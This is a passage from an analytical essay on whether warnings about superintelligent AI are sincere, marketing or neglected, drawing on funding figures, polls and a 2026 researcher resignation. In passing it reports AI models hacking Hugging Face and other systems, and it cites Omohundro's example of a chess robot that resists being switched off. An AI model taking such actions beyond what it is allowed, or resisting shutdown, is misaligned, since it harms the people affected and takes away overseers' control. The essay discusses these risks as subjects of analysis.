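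Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. He is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google for ten years before resigning in 2023. But Hinton's resignation still supports Alexander's argument, because Hinton began campaigning about the danger after leaving the company that could have gained from his warnings. The third scientist, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

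A better argument is that Amodei and Altman voiced the worry before ChatGPT or Claude existed, so they cannot have invented it to sell those products. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. Altman published his two posts about superhuman machine intelligence in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI.

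These dates refute the claim that the worry began as marketing, but they don't rule out the weaker charges. A person can believe in a danger for years and then find that talking about it is useful. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar pattern in 1983. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because the laws closed their competitors for the day. Someone at an AI company can both sincerely believe the warnings and profit from them.

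A company's actions are better evidence of its beliefs than its leaders' past statements. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls the remedies in Amodei's September essay "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is reining in its own development. Amodei would answer that a company that stopped alone would only hand the lead to others. That may be true, but someone who wanted a reputation for caution without slowing down would say the same thing, so outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's conduct whether its concern is sincere.

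Alexander is right that a plot by AI companies to spread these warnings would be risky. Companies that wanted to be left alone would do better to say their products were safe, as tobacco companies did. But his argument rebuts only the charge of a deliberate scheme, which many critics don't make. Marcus objects to the effect of the warnings, and Ball thinks the industry's leaders have come to believe their own story.

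### Motives, testimony and arguments

The critics have motives too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups with an interest in keeping AI unregulated promoted much of the criticism that followed the September resignation. Sacks is an investor and LeCun runs an AI company. Disqualifying everyone with a stake in the answer would leave few speakers on either side.

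A warning about AI is weaker evidence when the person giving it profits from alarm. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% belief that the danger is serious. If it is serious, any insider has an 80% chance of warning about it. If it isn't, an insider with nothing to gain has a 10% chance of warning about it by mistake, while one who profits from alarm has a 60% chance. A warning from the disinterested insider should raise the reader's belief to about 30%, but one from the insider who profits should raise it only to about 7%. The second warning is very weak evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

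By the same reasoning, a warning deserves more weight when the speaker stands to lose something by giving it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI in 2024, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal is good evidence that he believed his warnings, but not that they were correct.

An argument's premises and logic are the same whoever presents it. A customer has reason to be suspicious when an umbrella seller says it will rain, but if the seller points to a dark cloud, the customer can look up and check. Rejecting an argument because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. Omohundro's example of a chess robot that resists being switched off would be just as good or bad if a company had paid him to think of it.

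The philosopher Huw Price applied this point to the *Nature* editorial, which had likened the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), he says that decision-makers should ignore attacks on the motives of people who warn of danger, unless those attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. His example is the space shuttle Challenger. The evening before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued for hours that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials reacted with disdain, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the seven people on board died.

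The engineers had nothing to gain from delaying the launch, and their employer had an important customer to please. They were much more like researchers who leave AI companies to speak out than like a chief executive raising money. But Price's rule covers both cases, because he allows for motives that affect credibility. A reader could use it to discount Amodei's estimate of the danger without discounting his reasons for it.

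The discount matters more when outsiders can't check a claim. Anyone can work through the argument about misaligned goals, and a computer can check a proof. But nobody outside Anthropic can check its estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, or see much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of how fast the company is progressing. Readers have to take someone's word on such questions, and they have good reason to trust a government tester or an independent evaluator more than a company that is raising money.

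## Whether the subject is still neglected

In 2015 Altman complained that people discussed the dangers of SMI but neglected the remedies. Attention to SMI has grown greatly since then. The heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown, and most Americans tell pollsters they are worried. A reader could therefore accept that SMI is possible, may be near, may be dangerous and is worth preparing for, and still think it already gets enough attention.

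### What neglect means

A subject can get little attention in absolute terms, little compared with other dangers of similar size, or so little that one more researcher or dollar would achieve unusually much. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a rare disease may have only three researchers in the world, but if none has a promising idea, a fourth may add nothing.

The effect of one more dollar matters most to someone choosing where to give money. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, estimate it from a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the scheme an exact form:

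good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar).

The three factors on the right are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. The intermediate terms cancel, so the formula is true by definition, and all the uncertainty is in the numbers people put into it. Neglectedness here depends only on how much people already spend. An extra $1 million increases spending by 10% in a field that spends $10 million a year, but by only 0.1% in one that spends $1 billion.

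The formula fits research better than other kinds of attention. The thousandth article about extinction may achieve nothing or even do harm, and ten congressional hearings may change nothing before an eleventh leads to a majority for a bill.

### Research

In 2015 GiveWell could list nearly all the organisations working on the problem, and the two main institutes spent about $1 million a year each. By 2025 the field had about 1,100 full-time staff, up from 400 in 2022, according to counts by Stephen McAleese. About 600 of the 2025 staff did technical research, and the rest mostly worked on policy. The counts rely on organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so they miss many university researchers who study related problems under other names.

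The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety, although the number of safety papers per year roughly quadrupled over that period. The observatory used a broad definition of safety, so the share that dealt with anything like SMI was smaller.

Estimates put outside funding for AI safety research in 2024 at a little over $100 million. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion as companies invested heavily in AI. That is about $6,500 for every dollar of outside safety funding. The figures are from different years, but even if safety funding had tripled since 2024, the ratio would still be above 2,000 to one.

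This ratio is striking but doesn't prove neglect. Most of the $650 billion pays for buildings and chips, and nobody expects inspecting a bridge to cost as much as building it. The safety figure also leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which they rarely publish. Comparing safety spending with spending on other dangers is more informative. Around 2020 foundations gave roughly $50 million a year to reduce the risk of nuclear war, so AI safety now probably gets more from donors than nuclear security does. But the American government alone spends about $2.5 billion a year to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and materials, and no government spends close to that much on controlling SMI.

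Funding could soon grow much faster. In October 2025 the foundation that controls OpenAI promised $25 billion for work on health and on making society resilient to AI, without saying how it would divide the money. If a tenth went to resilience over ten years, that would be $250 million a year, more than twice the 2024 total. But much of this might go to problems that have little to do with SMI, and the field would depend even more on a company it is supposed to scrutinise.

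### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Coxon also said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.

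Outsiders can't check what executives say in private, but a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, agreed with Coxon in public. In a reply to him, Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought that existing models posed little risk and that Anthropic was trying its best, but he wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. That admission is better evidence of neglect than his percentage, because he leads this research at Anthropic and knows its state firsthand.

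Paul Christiano, who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Amodei and others in 2016, soon added that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called it absurd to race ahead at all costs. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described people at the companies as increasingly convinced that they couldn't safely slow the race on their own, and therefore asking governments and rivals to restrain everyone.

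The following weekend Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, and Altman and Musk supported him. In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cited an expert who thought such an agreement could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

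Researchers had quit AI companies and issued similar warnings before, without causing anything like this reaction. Readers may have taken this warning about future break-ins more seriously because they had just heard about real ones that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems.

### What the polls measure

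The public was worried about AI long before the events of September. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44% of Americans were worried that machines with artificial intelligence could one day threaten the human race. When the university asked again in 2023, 55% were. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned (38% and 35%) that future AI could threaten human survival. Some of the rise since 2023 may be due to the different wording of the question.

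Poll results in 2026 varied widely with the question asked. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported an online poll for Politico in which 17% called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken before the summer's hacks, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Other polls asked whether AI was developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought so at 63% in February, and Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that AP-NORC found 64% in October.

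| Poll, 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| The Argument, May and June | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| Politico, mid-September | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, late September | They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
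| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The two polls about speed are the closest thing to a measurement before and after the September panic, and they give no sign that it made more people think AI was moving too fast. Pew's share rises to 75% if we leave out the 16% who weren't sure, which makes it easier to compare with the AP-NORC poll, where almost everyone chose one of the three answers. The panic may have made people who already held that view more worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in a September poll that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

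These polls also cover much more than SMI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who fears that terrorists will use chatbots can say that future AI threatens human survival without having thought about misaligned goals.

### Whether worry changes what people do

Few voters treat the danger as a priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI off that list. Only about 2% both thought extinction was likely and listed AI. About one in 14 of the people who thought AI would probably end humanity ranked it in their top two issues, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Because the percentages are rounded, the real difference could easily be zero. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone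 seems to have had almost no effect on how important people considered it.

The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because AI could have been the third most important issue for all of them. But it is hard to believe that a quarter of voters both expected extinction and had thought seriously about it. People often answer questions about remote things without working out what their answers imply. Lakshya Jain, who ran the poll, argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, after which opinion can change very quickly. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that it would take a crisis to change opinion.

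The midterm elections in November fitted this pattern. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, so most voters chose one of these two issues. Voters did care about AI's local effects. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities opposed building data centres in their communities. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found before the election that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter rules for AI, but voters can state such a preference without having to weigh it against others.

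Americans are also using AI more even as their opinion of it worsens. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good* reports that 55% of people surveyed in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who used it for research rose from 37% to more than half. This is weak evidence that the worry is insincere, because one person giving up chatbots doesn't make SMI less likely, just as one commuter giving up driving doesn't stop climate change. Voting, donating and contacting politicians are better tests of sincerity, and so is giving up a job, as Coxon did.

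### Attention from governments

In 2015 hardly any government had a policy on SMI. By July 2026 the American government was intervening in the release of particular models. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls had cut off access to two of Anthropic's models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar.

That month employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,171 signatories at one count and more than 1,300 by September. That was more than the number of full-time safety staff McAleese had found in the whole field a year earlier. The signatories included Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement said that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow down deliberately, and it asked the American government to support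 an international effort to develop them, but it did not ask anyone to slow down.

The economics blog Noahpinion found three claims in the statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. Someone could accept the first two and reject the third because slower progress could also delay new medicines, but having the option doesn't commit anyone to using it. The signatories' request is close to the modest case for attention, because the tools for slowing down would take too long to build in an emergency.

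China's leaders have begun to discuss the danger openly. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The same month Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control.

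Such statements show that the subject has reached the most powerful people in the world, but a sentence about human control commits neither country to anything the other could verify. Trump has also dismissed warnings about extinction, and he has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage.

Officials and former officials may be more worried than government policy suggests. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. A majority put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level they would accept. The foreword describes a "gap between judgment and action" in which the practitioners agreed that the government lacks an independent capacity to test AI systems, but their agreement hasn't been enough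 to make institutions act.

The finding is less dramatic than it sounds, because "at or above" includes people whose estimate exactly equalled their limit and who might therefore be willing to continue. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, supported the survey, and 111 people can't represent everyone who works in national security. Still, the respondents work in a profession used to weighing catastrophic risks against military advantage, and few had an obvious reason to help AI companies advertise their products.

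A larger survey found similar pessimism about institutions. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected of AI governance by 2035. More than 80% expected it to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic bodies such as regulators and courts would keep up with the technology.

### Whether the subject gets more than its evidence warrants

Some researchers think the subject gets too much attention. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who once led the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the AI Impacts survey's questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. He thought the survey focused on how much to worry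 rather than on analysing the risks carefully and finding policies to reduce them.

Dietterich is right that answers based on an assumption can't support the assumption. But the survey's question about whether future AI advances would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment did not require researchers to assume that anyone would build such a machine, and their median answer was still 5%. His complaint about framing is harder to dismiss, because mentioning extinction at all may make people take it more seriously.

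A University College London survey avoided this problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that the existential threat was not their main concern. This is good evidence about what comes to researchers' minds first, but it doesn't contradict the 5% median. A researcher who gives extinction a one in 20 chance expects it not to happen, and may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Similarly, most people would say they worry more about money or their health than about a house fire, but they still buy fire insurance.

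In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If typical researchers think this, worry extends well beyond a small group of campaigners. But "slowing or stopping" covers both a few more months of testing and an end to the work. Some researchers may support a slowdown only if every country takes part, and some may favour it because they worry about jobs or misinformation rather than extinction.

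Whether research on SMI gets too little money depends partly on how dangerous SMI is, and the formula for neglectedness shows how much. Suppose again that only people alive today count and that the risk is 1%, so the expected loss is 82 million lives. In Jones's quick calculation, spending 1% more on safety lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size. In a field that spends $100 million a year, another $1 million would then save 8,200 expected lives, at about $122 each. In a field that spends $1 billion, the same sum would save 820 lives at $1,220 each. At some level of spending, another dollar does no more good than it would at a malaria charity that saves a life for $5,000:

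| Chance of catastrophe | Annual safety spending at which the malaria charity becomes as good |
|---|---|
| 5% (median AI researcher, 2023) | $20.5 billion |
| 1% | $4.1 billion |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | $1.6 billion |
| One in a million | $410,000 |

The field receives a little over $100 million a year, which is far too little by any of the first three estimates. By the last estimate, it is more than 240 times what the field should receive, and even the combined spending of the two small institutes of 2015 was too high.

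The table depends just as much on the assumption about effectiveness, which nobody has measured. If 1% more spending lowered the risk by only 0.001% of its size, every threshold would be a tenth as high. The threshold at the superforecasters' estimate would then be about $156 million, not much more than the field already gets. More money might also help little if too few people can do the work well, in which case training would have to come first.

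After September, few Americans can have missed the claim that AI might kill everyone, so repeating it publicly is unlikely to teach them much. The remaining gaps are mostly technical. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that people don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement, although AI companies are starting to pursue it. Dietterich's objection points to the same kind of gap. Critics who think the warnings go beyond the evidence also have reason to want more research, since careful analysis might show that the danger is smaller than the headlines suggest.
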